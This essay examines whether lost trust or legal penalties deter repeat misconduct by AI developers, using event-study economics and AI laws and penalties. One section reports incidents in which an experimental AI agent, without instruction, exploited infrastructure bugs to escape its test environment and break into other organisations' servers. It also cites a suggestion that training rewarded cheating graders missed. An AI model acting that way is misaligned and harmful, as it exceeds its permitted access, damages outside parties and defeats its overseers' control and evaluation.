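# Do reputational sanctions deter repeated misconduct at AI developers?

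## What a reputational sanction is and when it deters

A reputational sanction is the loss a company bears when the people who deal with it trust it less and offer it worse terms. A legal penalty is a fine, damages award, settlement or order that comes through a court or regulator. Companies that break the law or deceive people may face both, and economists and lawyers have long argued over which does more to change their behavior. The argument now extends to AI developers, the companies that train and release large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of their public promises about safety are voluntary commitments that no law enforces, so if anything makes a developer keep them, it is probably the fear of losing trust.

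It is harder to tell whether that fear stops a developer from offending again than whether a scandal hurts it. A company can lose a great deal after a scandal and still find, a month later, that it would profit from cutting corners. Its past losses are the same whatever it chooses, so the choice depends on what it expects to lose next time. Repeated misconduct is therefore a better test of deterrence than the size of any one loss.

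Repeated misconduct means a further act of a similar kind after an earlier one became public, since people can't punish misconduct they don't know about. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Most of the 19 incidents on the company's reporting page date from May or June 2026, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The public first learned of the problem in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, so those earlier incidents don't count as repeated misconduct even though they came to light later. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a further escape from a test environment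 on 20 September. That escape came after the problem was public, so it could count as repeated misconduct if it was misconduct at all.

### Who punishes, and how

Misconduct here covers breaking the law, misleading people, breaking a published commitment, and causing harm through a risk the company knew of and neglected. Courts and regulators impose legal penalties, while counterparties, meaning anyone who does business with the company, impose the reputational sanction by leaving or demanding better terms. For example, a customer may cancel a subscription or ask for a discount, an engineer may want more pay before joining, and a lender may charge a higher rate. An outsider, meaning someone the company harms but who does no business with it, cannot impose this sanction because they have no business to withdraw or terms to change.

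These people can react out of self-interest, without wanting to punish anyone. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, distinguishes this reaction from stigma, in which members of a community set out to make a wrongdoer suffer. Stigma works less well in large markets because each person who joins a boycott gives something up, so everyone has a reason to leave it to others. A customer who switches because she no longer believes what the company says about its product is acting in her own interest, and millions of strangers can do the same without anyone organising them.

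Bad publicity therefore becomes a reputational sanction only if a counterparty acts on it, for example if a ministry drops a contract or an insurer raises its price. Business Today's *US agencies hit as OpenAI bots bypass website security controls* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used an address to the United Nations General Assembly to criticise OpenAI for waiting two months before it notified the bodies its agents had affected. Such a speech is very bad publicity, but plenty of bad publicity may lead to no such response.

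### The profit that trust earns

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the standard explanation of why a company would care what its customers believe if it could make more money by deceiving them. The paper assumes that buyers cannot check quality before they pay, that no court enforces the seller's promise, and that managers care only about wealth, not honesty. To give reputation the best conditions they can think of, Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers tell one another everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all of them by the next period.

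Even then, reputation fails to deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. A firm then earns nothing extra by staying honest and loses nothing when buyers leave, so it will cheat every time. Cheating becomes unprofitable only when the price is far enough above cost that the present value of the extra profit the firm would lose exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Present value counts later profit for less than profit today. Klein and Leffler measure the margin over the costs a firm could recover by closing down, so money it has sunk into a brand or specialised equipment also keeps it honest.

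Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the extra profit also repays the firm for having built a good name. A working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), gives the smallest margin that keeps a seller honest as the interest rate between one sale and the next, times the money the seller would save by switching to the lowest quality on the market. Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, the lowest quality costs $60, and the interest rate is 10%. The good product must then sell for at least $104. At that price, a seller who cheats once and leaves the market makes $104 minus $60, or $44. An honest seller earns $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is also worth $44 today. At any lower price, cheating would be more profitable.

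The margin has to be larger when buyers are slow to notice a drop in quality. In Shapiro's model, the $4 margin becomes $8 if buyers notice only half the time, and $20 if they notice one time in five. The same calculation applies to buyers who revise their opinion of a seller only gradually. Klein and Leffler also concede that cheating is more attractive when some buyers forget past cheating or are too new to have known about it.

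Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of a quality that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. The example fits AI developers well. Financiarul reports that in a single week of autumn 2026, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. If a developer needs two or three months to find out what its own agents did, its customers are unlikely to find out sooner.

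### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Applied to a company that faces both kinds of penalty, the idea gives a simple condition. Misconduct is deterred when

G < p(F + R)

where G is the gain from the misconduct, p is the probability of exposure, F is the legal penalty and R is the reputational loss. For an AI developer, G may be time as much as money, since a skipped safeguard can bring a release forward.

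A heavy sanction can fail to deter when exposure is uncertain. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by hiding a flaw and has a 50% chance of being exposed (p = 0.5). Exposure would bring a $15 million fine and a reputational loss of $300 million in business. The total penalty of $315 million is well above the gain, but because the developer would bear it only half the time, the expected penalty is $157.5 million, and hiding the flaw is still profitable on average. It would become unprofitable if the reputational loss exceeded $385 million, the fine exceeded $100 million, or the probability of exposure exceeded about 63.5%.

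The example assumes that counterparties learn of the misconduct only when it comes to light, so p scales down both penalties. In Iacobucci's model, by contrast, observers always see what the company did, and the only uncertainty is whether a court can prove it. The reputational loss is then certain, and the expected penalty on the same figures is $307.5 million, which is enough to deter the developer. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on what counterparties can see for themselves. Customers may notice that a chatbot has become worse, but they will not notice that staff skipped a safety test unless somebody tells them.

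R also depends on how the rest of the industry behaves. Counterparties avoid an offender because its conduct shows it to be a worse partner than its rivals. In Iacobucci's model, the loss shrinks when good and bad firms act alike, because observers can't tell them apart. A developer facing a reputational loss therefore has good reason to argue that the whole industry has the same problem.

After a company is exposed, journalists and regulators watch it more closely, which raises p. But the company may also have less trust left to lose, which lowers R. In Klein and Leffler's model, a company known to cheat has already lost its whole premium, so reputation no longer restrains it. Suppose exposure in the invented case raises p to 0.7 and cuts R to $200 million. The expected penalty for a second offence is then $150.5 million, slightly less than for the first, despite the closer scrutiny.

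Economists have tried to put numbers on this kind of calculation for foreign bribery. *Foreign Bribery*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, uses all 143 American enforcement actions from 1978 to May 2013 against listed companies for bribing foreign officials. It estimates that a company paying bribes had a 6.4% chance of getting caught in any given year. To eliminate the expected profit from the average bribe-tainted project, total penalties would have had to be 8.3 times as large, or the chance of detection would have had to rise to 52.8%. Companies that bribed without also committing accounting fraud suffered no significant loss of reputation, so nearly all of their penalty came from fines and other legal costs. Nobody can count undetected bribes, and the 6.4% estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies were paying them, though the paper reports that its results hold under other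 assumptions.

### Accident, negligence and misconduct

All of this assumes that somebody at the company made a choice, as somebody does when a company conceals a fact or breaks a promise. It is plainly misconduct for a developer to tell the public that its agents did not enter another organisation's systems when it knows they did, or to ship an untested model after publishing a commitment to test every model before release. OpenAI's two-month delay in notifying affected organisations comes close to concealment, but the delay alone does not show whether the company was hiding something or still working out what happened.

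An AI agent that acts without authorisation during a test is a much harder case. According to Inc. Russia's account of the Hugging Face break-in, an experimental model received an almost impossible task of finding security flaws. Without being told to, it exploited bugs in OpenAI's infrastructure, left the isolated test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI attributes the episode to an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the interaction of several agents. According to Business Today, it describes incidents on US government websites as "model misalignment".

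The same break-in could be an accident, negligence or misconduct. It was an accident if OpenAI took reasonable care against the risks it could foresee. It was negligence if OpenAI should have seen the danger or guarded against it better. That negligence was misconduct if OpenAI knew of the risk and went ahead without dealing with it, or if the carelessness itself broke a law.

The most direct evidence on what OpenAI knew comes from three New York Times reporters, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. They saw messages in which two employees warned top executives, months before the break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and according to the employees no extra safeguards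 followed. If that account is right, it strongly supports the charge that the company knew of the risk and neglected it. It may not prove the charge, because that depends on how specific the messages were, and a warning about weak monitoring is less specific than a warning that agents will attack other companies.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knew of the threats, failed to isolate its experimental systems and misled consumers about how reliable its technology was. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies systematic neglect and says it is being singled out for risks that every large developer faces. One would expect this argument from a company whose reputational loss depends on how it compares with its rivals. The blogger thezvi calls some of OpenAI's conduct before the break-in "highly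 negligent" but says the company has acted far more responsibly since. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has suggested that OpenAI's training may have rewarded cheating that its automatic graders missed. If he is right, the company's own methods were the cause, but that would not show that anyone there knew of the problem.

Blame matters to deterrence because counterparties infer different things from different faults. A company that hides a flaw has shown that it is willing to deceive, and its customers can reasonably expect to be deceived next. An accident may reflect the company's competence, or only its luck. Penalties are also less able to deter accidents because nobody decides to cause them, though a penalty can lead a company to spend more on precautions.

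A repeat incident is also harder to excuse. Before July 2026, a developer could perhaps say that it had not expected agents to leave a test environment and attack strangers. No developer can say that now, so if agents escape again, the argument will be about whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

### Three views of what restrains companies

Some hold that lost trust deters companies more than fines do. They can cite estimates such as the one in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, which puts the reputational loss from false accounts at more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Critics reply that customers and investors punish only what threatens them, so only law deters harm to outsiders. Roy Shapira argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) that reputational and legal sanctions depend on each other, and Iacobucci's model lends support to this view. On this account, legal proceedings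 give the people who deal with a company much of the information they react to, and the size of the legal penalty affects what they infer from an offence.

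## The case that lost trust deters firms more than fines do

Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, has argued since the 1990s that markets punish fraud far more heavily than courts do. After the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had published false accounts, a University of Washington article reported his view that the value of a law-abiding reputation would prevent such scandals better than tighter regulation. Enron still showed a profit of $880 million for 2000 after it corrected its accounts. Even if half of that was bogus, Karpoff said, the company had a core of profitable business. It collapsed because buyers and sellers of electricity no longer trusted it to keep its side of a deal.

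A company pays a fine once, but lost trust costs it money on every later sale and loan. That loss can begin before a prosecutor proves any wrongdoing. In the same University of Washington article, Karpoff warns against sharply raising the criminal penalties for fraud. He thinks reputation would then do less to prevent fraud and consumers would pay more.

### How to find lost trust in a share price

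Lost trust hurts a company largely through sales that never happen, which its accounts don't record. Economists therefore estimate the loss from the share price, which reflects what investors expect the company to earn. They use an event study, which measures how far the share price moves, beyond the market's movement, when news breaks. If a share falls 27% on a day when the market falls 2%, they attribute 25 percentage points of the fall to the news. Multiplying that 25% by the company's market value on the day before gives the loss in dollars.

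In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied companies that American authorities had accused of false accounting. They added up the share price losses on each day that brought news of a case, from the first sign of trouble through the investigation and the charges to the settlement. They left out the days in between because the average case lasted more than 50 months, and share prices move for many other reasons in that time.

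They then split the total:

Reputational loss = total fall in share value − legal penalties − reversal of false inflation

The legal penalties are fines and settlements of shareholder lawsuits. Investors don't know these amounts when the news breaks, so the method relies on their guesses being right on average.

False accounts make a company look more valuable than it is, so its shares would fall once the truth came out even if nobody trusted it any less. In the paper's example, a company has $100 of assets on its books, and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150. Its managers then invent another $10 of assets, which lifts the value to $165. When investors learn the truth, the value drops back by $15. Karpoff and his co-authors estimated this reversal for real companies by multiplying each firm's largest asset write-off in any one year of the case by the usual ratio of market value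 to book value in its industry.

In April 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Xerox, the copier maker, had booked more than $3 billion of equipment revenue too early between 1997 and 2000, raising its pre-tax earnings by about $1.5 billion. In Karpoff's chart of the case, shareholders lost about $5.0 billion, of which $1.139 billion was the correction of an inflated share price and $0.523 billion was legal penalties. That leaves a reputational loss of about $3.33 billion, more than six times the legal penalties. Karpoff's text gives a slightly different sum.

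### How large the losses are

Xerox is close to the average. Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 cases of false accounting that the SEC and the Department of Justice opened from 1978 to 2002. The average legal penalty was $23.5 million, and more than half of the firms paid neither a fine nor a settlement. Shareholders of the 384 firms with enough data lost $152.5 billion. Legal penalties made up $13.6 billion of this and the reversal of inflated share values $37.4 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, about 7.5 times the legal penalties, was attributed to lost reputation. For every $1 by which firms had inflated their value, they lost that dollar when the truth came out, another $0.36 through legal penalties, and $2.71 through lost reputation.

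A few very large cases dominate these totals. The average loss per firm was $397 million, but the median was only about $21 million. The conclusion doesn't depend on those cases, because the remainder is an even larger share of the loss when calculated with medians.

Most of the damage also came early. Shares fell by 25% on average on the day of the first bad news, such as a company admitting irregularities or its auditor leaving. They fell by about 10% when the authorities first disclosed their proceedings. This fits the idea that investors react before a verdict. However, the sample contains only companies that the authorities later pursued, so it can't show how investors treat a company they expect the authorities to leave alone.

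The pattern extends beyond false accounts. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) covers 132 cases of alleged or actual fraud from 1978 to 1987, including fraud against customers and other business partners. According to the University of Washington, the companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and legal costs explained only 5.5% of that. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Unlike the 2008 paper, they did not subtract the losses that merely reversed share price gains from false accounts, so their figure is probably too high for cases involving such accounts.

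Share prices reflect only what investors expect customers to do. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, looked for reports of what customers actually did. When companies faced criminal allegations, there were often reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings and that managers or employees had left. These reports were more common when the victims were customers than when they were outsiders. They are closer to direct evidence of lost trust than share prices are, because they describe customers' own decisions to stop dealing with a company.

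### What else the remainder may contain

The remainder includes anything that lowers a share price other than legal penalties and the reversal. Karpoff and colleagues deliberately include the cost of managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new internal controls. A company would bear both costs even if every customer stayed loyal, so they are not reputational sanctions in the sense of worse terms from people who trust the company less.

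A more serious problem is that false accounts often hide a weak business. Suppose the company in the example above had invented its $10 of assets because its growth had stalled. When the truth comes out, investors value it at 1.2 times its assets instead of 1.5. Its value falls from $165 to $120, a loss of $45. The method would subtract $15 as the reversal and count the other $30 as lost reputation, although investors trust the company no less and have only learned that its prospects are poor.

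The paper addresses this problem with a test that assumes investors had valued firms 50% more highly than the historical averages. The reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. But this test raises only the value of the false assets. In the example, it would raise the reversal from $15 to $22.50 and still leave $22.50 counted as reputational loss when there was none.

The estimates for single firms are also very noisy. For 78 of the 384 firms, the remainder was zero or negative, which would mean that exposure for fraud had not harmed their reputation or had even improved it. The result also depends on how one measures the reversal. For 47 firms, Karpoff and his co-authors calculated it both from written-off assets and from corrected earnings. Lost reputation made up 47% of the total loss by the first method and 72% by the second. They used written-off assets, the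 more cautious choice, for their main result, but a gap of 25 points on the same firms is a good reason not to rely on the $3.33 billion for Xerox or any other single estimate.

Other researchers' results also vary widely. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) combines 480 estimates from 111 event studies, which covered about 32,500 financial crimes in 17 countries. On average, shares fell by 4.8% over the few days around the news. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print large and clear results more readily than small or uncertain ones, reduced that figure to 2.1%. De Batz and Kočenda say that the literature exaggerates the effect more than threefold. This is true of the fall per day, which the correction reduced from 1.8% to 0.5%, but it reduced the fall over the whole period by only a little more than half.

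This affects the estimated reputational loss even more than the total loss. Imagine a company worth $1 billion that faces $10 million in legal penalties and whose share price was not falsely inflated. If its shares fall by 4.8%, it loses $48 million, of which $38 million looks like lost reputation. If they fall by 2.1%, it loses $21 million, of which $11 million looks like lost reputation. The total loss is 56% smaller in the second case, but the reputational part is 71% smaller and barely larger than the legal penalty.

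The correction does not apply directly to the 2008 paper, because Karpoff and his co-authors studied every federal case rather than a selection and added up losses over years rather than days. De Batz and Kočenda also find that markets react most strongly to accounting fraud and to crimes in common-law countries such as the United States. The 2008 paper covers American accounting fraud, so its figures are probably near the top of the range for corporate misconduct in general.

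### The defenders' replies

Karpoff and colleagues answer that most of their choices understate the reputational loss. Of the 384 firms, 190 failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, and the estimate leaves out any losses after trading stopped. The researchers also counted fines at full value, although companies often pay less. When they assumed unreported defence costs were as large as all fines and settlements combined, the reputational loss was still more than half of the total.

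In a University of Washington press release, Karpoff explained the losses by saying that firms that cheat "lose customers and face higher financing costs". He and his co-authors inferred both effects from share prices, without observing either, and left open whether they would later show up in the companies' results. They report that Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009) examined this question for other kinds of misconduct and found that companies with reputational losses later earned less and paid more for capital.

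The drop in later earnings is good evidence that the remainder is not just measurement error, since errors in a share-price calculation would not reduce earnings. It does less to rule out poor prospects as the cause, because a company that lied to hide a failing business would also earn less later. Alexander's reports of lost customers help more here, although customers may leave a failing company for reasons other than distrust.

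Still, about 87% of the remainder would have to come from something other than lost trust before the reputational loss fell to the level of the legal penalties. American companies caught falsifying their accounts in those years very likely lost more from distrust than from legal penalties, although the exact multiple of 7.5 deserves little confidence.

### From a large loss to deterrence

A heavy loss after exposure deters only if exposure is likely enough. The 2008 paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely it must be. Take a company that inflates its value by $1 and suppose, generously, that it gains the whole dollar while the fraud stays hidden. If exposed, it loses $4.08, including that dollar, so fraud stops paying once the chance of exposure exceeds about 25%. If lost trust cost nothing, the company would lose only $1.36, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed about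 74%. When the chance is between those two figures, lost trust could make an otherwise profitable fraud unprofitable.

Whether the prospect of lost trust deters fraud in practice depends on the chance of being caught, which nobody knows. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of enforcement cases with the number of firms that corrected their accounts and put the chance at about 40%, an estimate they call very rough. Other researchers have estimated 25%. De Batz and Kočenda cite an estimate that American authorities catch and sanction only 3.5% of false accounts. A firm can expect to lose more from fraud than it gains if the chance is 40%, to roughly break even at 25%, and to lose only about 14 cents for each dollar gained at 3.5%. The lowest figure may understate the threat, because a newspaper can expose a company that no authority ever sanctions. Karpoff and his co-authors accept that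 deterrence depends on the chance of being caught, but they decline to say how large legal penalties should be because they studied only firms that were caught.

Shareholders bear most of the loss in share value, but managers decide whether to cheat. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in a companion paper that 93% of the people whom the authorities named in such cases had lost their jobs by the end of the proceedings. Many also lost money on their own shares. If managers expect these losses, the threat reaches the people who decide whether to cheat.

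Later evidence is less reassuring. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) adds up what top managers gained and lost from serious cases between 2003 and 2015. The gains included bonuses and profits on shares, and the losses included fines, lost salary and the fall in value of their remaining shares. On average a manager gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million. But companies fired only 39% of the managers, and 25.9% came out ahead even though the misconduct was discovered. If managers had faced a 25% chance of discovery and known exactly what they stood to gain and lose, more than half would have found it worthwhile to cheat.

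The two figures for lost jobs don't prove that punishment became milder. The 93% covers only people named by the authorities, whereas Amiram and colleagues also included cases without any official action. Their comparison between types of case is more informative. Where the SEC had acted, only 2.7% of managers gained more than they lost. Where a company had corrected its accounts and its shares had plunged, with no SEC case or shareholder lawsuit in the sample, 32.1% did. Some of these managers may have made honest mistakes, and the SEC probably picks the worst offenders, so the contrast overstates the effect of the law. It still counts against the idea that a collapse in the share price is enough to deter managers.

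A penalty also deters managers only if they foresee it. Karpoff himself says that the executives of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, underestimated the value of their reputations. If so, the threat of lost trust failed to deter the two firms that best illustrate how much it can cost. He replies that other executives learn from such scandals what they stand to lose. That may be true, but in a survey that Amiram and colleagues cite, 60% of chief financial officers said that firms misreport because they expect nobody to notice. Managers who expect that will not be deterred by a larger fine or a greater loss of trust.

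The 2008 paper addresses reoffending only in a passing remark that repeat offences were rare in its sample. About half of the firms with full data failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, so many of them had no opportunity to offend again.

### Why the argument seems to fit AI developers

Users who stop trusting one chatbot can switch to another, and skilled researchers who lose faith in their employer can join a rival. A developer that deceives either group could therefore lose a lot, though people who can easily leave may not do so. A developer that must keep raising money to pay for computing power also depends on investors and lenders, who can ask for better terms whenever they have doubts.

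In their 2008 paper, Karpoff and colleagues expected reputation to matter most at companies that rely on promises too costly to write into a contract. An AI developer makes many such promises, since it would be very hard to specify in a contract what counts as careful testing of a new model. The paper used research spending and a high share of intangible assets, such as patents and brands, as signs that a company relies on such promises. The results gave the expectation some support, as lost reputation made up a larger part of the total loss at firms with either sign, and also at firms with heavy debts.

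The support is modest. If there were no real link, results as strong as those for research and intangible assets would still occur by chance six or seven times in a hundred. The link with intangible assets also weakens when the loss is measured in dollars rather than as a share of the total. The research measure records only whether a company spends anything on research, so an AI developer and a copier maker fall into the same group.

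The kind of misconduct probably matters more than the kind of company. Karpoff and his co-authors say that false financial accounts, which mislead the investors who set the share price, cause unusually large reputational losses. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be lying to paying customers about how reliable a model is or what happens to their data. The argument is strongest here because the deceived customers can leave. Reputation protects outsiders much less, and Karpoff expects the reputational losses from harming them to be small or negligible.

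The method is also hard to apply to AI developers. An event study needs daily share prices, so it can't measure losses at a developer whose shares don't trade publicly. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but AI is only one of their businesses, so even a serious loss of trust in a chatbot might barely affect their share prices.

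## The case that only legal penalties deter harm to outsiders

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) explains why reputation may do little to protect outsiders. In its example, an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, and the chemicals hurt people who fish downstream. The plating is as good as before, so the company's customers have no reason of their own to leave.

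R is then close to zero in the deterrence condition, so misconduct is deterred only if G < pF. The invented developer from earlier could gain $200 million by hiding a flaw, with a 50% chance of exposure. It expected to lose $150 million in business and $7.5 million in fines when its customers were the victims, but it expects to lose only the $7.5 million when the victims are outsiders. A fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it.

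### Share prices after British fines

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested this on cases where a company's loss was unusually easy to measure. Between 2001 and early 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing until they had finished an investigation, then published the finding, the fine and any compensation together. In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out in pieces over several years. Investors also rarely sued companies in Britain, so they did not have to guess what else the company might pay, and a single movement in the share price reflected nearly the whole loss.

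Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. From those 83 they dropped cases where the news had leaked, nobody yet knew the compensation, or a change of owner or other company news could have distorted the result. That left 40. In 26 cases the victims were customers or investors, such as people to whom an insurer had mis-sold mortgage policies. In the other 14 the victims were outsiders, as when a bank neglected its checks against money laundering. The table gives the average results as percentages of a company's market value.

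| Victims | Share-price movement over three days | Fine | Compensation | Movement left after fine and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Outsiders (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.43 |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |

Shares fell only when the victims were customers or investors, even though fines for harming outsiders were higher on average. Shares rose slightly in the outsider cases, but the rise could easily be chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the company had not cheated its own customers.

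The study is best known for finding that the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, which is correct for the fine alone (1.41 / 0.15 = 9.4). The paper's conclusion gives the same multiple for fines and compensation combined, but the table's figures give a ratio of only about five.

Part of the fall might have come from profits that companies lost when they had to stop the misconduct. To check, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that clearly brought in money, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that did not, such as careless protection of customers' data. The losses were no larger in the first group, which makes lost trust the more likely explanation. The size of the fine did not predict the reputational loss.

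VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a column on the same study, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders. In the table, a company that harmed customers or investors lost 2.62% of its value in all, while one that harmed outsiders paid a fine of 0.19% of its value. Fines for harming outsiders might therefore have to be about 14 times as large to cost a company as much.

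The evidence for the result on outsiders is weak. Seven of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly to the regulator. HSBC and UBS, two large banks, each paid £100,000 for such failures. It is hard to name anyone who suffered from them, so investors' indifference is little evidence of how they would treat a company whose product injured strangers. The sample is also too small to rule out an average reputational loss of more than 1.5% in cases that harm outsiders. Armour and colleagues still found no fall when they put back the cases they had filtered out, which brought the number that harmed outsiders to 23 and slightly strengthens the result.

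### Share prices after pollution

Pollution is a better test because it has real victims, most of them outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, and fell further when the penalty was larger. It concluded that polluters are disciplined mostly by the law rather than by reputation.

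Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the study, reports a sample of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it first reported formal charges. Where the amounts were known, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleanup and legal compliance averaged $93.6 million.

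In the cases with known penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, but the share price fell by only 0.62%. This is more likely because some cases first reached the newspaper at settlement, when investors already knew about them, than because pollution improved the companies' reputations. Without those cases, lost reputation made up about 20.5% of the fall, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Karpoff and Lott's study of fraud, by contrast, legal costs explained only 5.5% of the loss.

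Mirova points out that the data predate social media and widespread sustainable investing, either of which might have made customers and investors less forgiving. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) partly answer this in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They reproduced the original result, then repeated the study on more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. They also found that legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value.

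In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues studied what firms did after serious environmental or social misconduct came to light. The firms did more to improve their reputations, but these efforts typically didn't help the people they had harmed. They were aimed at consumers, whatever the violation. This is what one would expect if managers worry about losing customers but don't expect outsiders to hurt the business.

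These studies are strong evidence that companies lose little trust when they harm outsiders, but they do not show that legal penalties prevent such harm. A company can pay a fine, see its market value fall by the same amount, and still have profited from polluting.

### The people an AI developer can harm

The same division can be applied to harm from AI, but less clearly. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine discuss the economist Mark Cohen's argument that a firm that falsifies documents or discharges waste may lead customers to doubt the safety or quality of its products. Harm to an outsider can therefore reduce customers' trust in a company if it is evidence of a risk to them.

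Paying users are customers, so the British results suggest that a developer would lose their trust by lying to them about its model's reliability or mishandling their data. The closest cases in the sample are mis-selling and misleading advertisements. The prediction could fail if users never find out or think every rival does the same.

People depicted in generated images are often in a much worse position. Suppose a man uses an image generator to turn a stranger's photograph into a sexual picture. He is the customer and got what he asked for, while the woman in the picture may never have used the product. The studies' logic predicts no reputational loss here, and the developer might even gain customers by allowing such pictures. It could still lose business if users feared that others would do the same to them, or if advertisers and app stores didn't want to be associated with the product.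 Regulators have had to step in over such images, including those made by xAI's chatbot Grok.

An organisation that an AI agent breaks into is also an outsider, unless it is a customer. The studies therefore imply that the Hugging Face break-in should have done little damage to trust in OpenAI, but their prediction seems weakest here. A company that lets an agent into its email and files has good reason to care whether the same developer's agents stay within the systems they are given, so it might reconsider its contract even if it has no sympathy for Hugging Face.

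A bank's customers could have reasoned the same way about its poor checks for money laundering, which suggest poor controls in general. Armour and colleagues' results give no sign that investors expected customers to do so. But the results included only four such cases, and weak checks on criminals' money don't directly threaten an honest customer's savings. An AI agent that can break into a stranger's system, however, could do the same damage inside a customer's system.

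A model might harm the public at large by helping someone spread a disease or shut down a power grid. Customers would be among the victims, but switching to another chatbot would leave them just as exposed to the first one's effects. The studies therefore give little reason to expect reputation to deter such harm. Customers might still leave out of self-interest, for example if they feared that the government would shut the service down.

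Legal damages also deter harm on this scale too weakly, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, increasing them adds no deterrence. A developer worth $50 billion that risks doing $500 billion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

### What the law can take from an AI developer

Several laws now set penalties that could apply to AI developers. The first three in the table below concern the makers of the largest models. The last, an older Illinois law on face scans, voiceprints and similar data, applies to many kinds of companies.

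| Law | Maximum penalty | Higher maximum for a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation | Yes, $3 million |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one | No |

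Only New York sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. But under the Illinois law, a company that has already lost one case would find it hard to argue that its next violation was merely negligent, so in practice a repeat could cost it five times as much.

In Europe, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover for any developer whose turnover exceeds €500 million. For a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion, in euros or dollars, that is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of the same developer's annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is about 79 minutes' worth.

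Only a penalty of more than $400 million would deter the hypothetical developer that could gain $200 million with a 50% chance of exposure. A European fine could be that large, but California prosecutors would have to prove more than 400 separate violations to reach that amount. Although a typical penalty under California's law would barely affect such a developer, the law still matters because it lets the attorney general penalise large developers for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. Following them used to be voluntary.

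Penalties that developers have faced vary just as widely. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $650 million to settle a claim that it had scanned users' faces without the consent required by the Illinois law. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The California attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents in November 2026, but the accusations have not yet led to a penalty.

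The Anthropic settlement is the most useful of these for judging the argument, because most of the authors were outsiders with no subscription to cancel, but copyright law allowed them to sue. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, a total 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Private claims like these grow with the number of victims. The California and New York laws on large models leave enforcement to the attorney general and give victims no right to sue.

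### When a fine is just a cost

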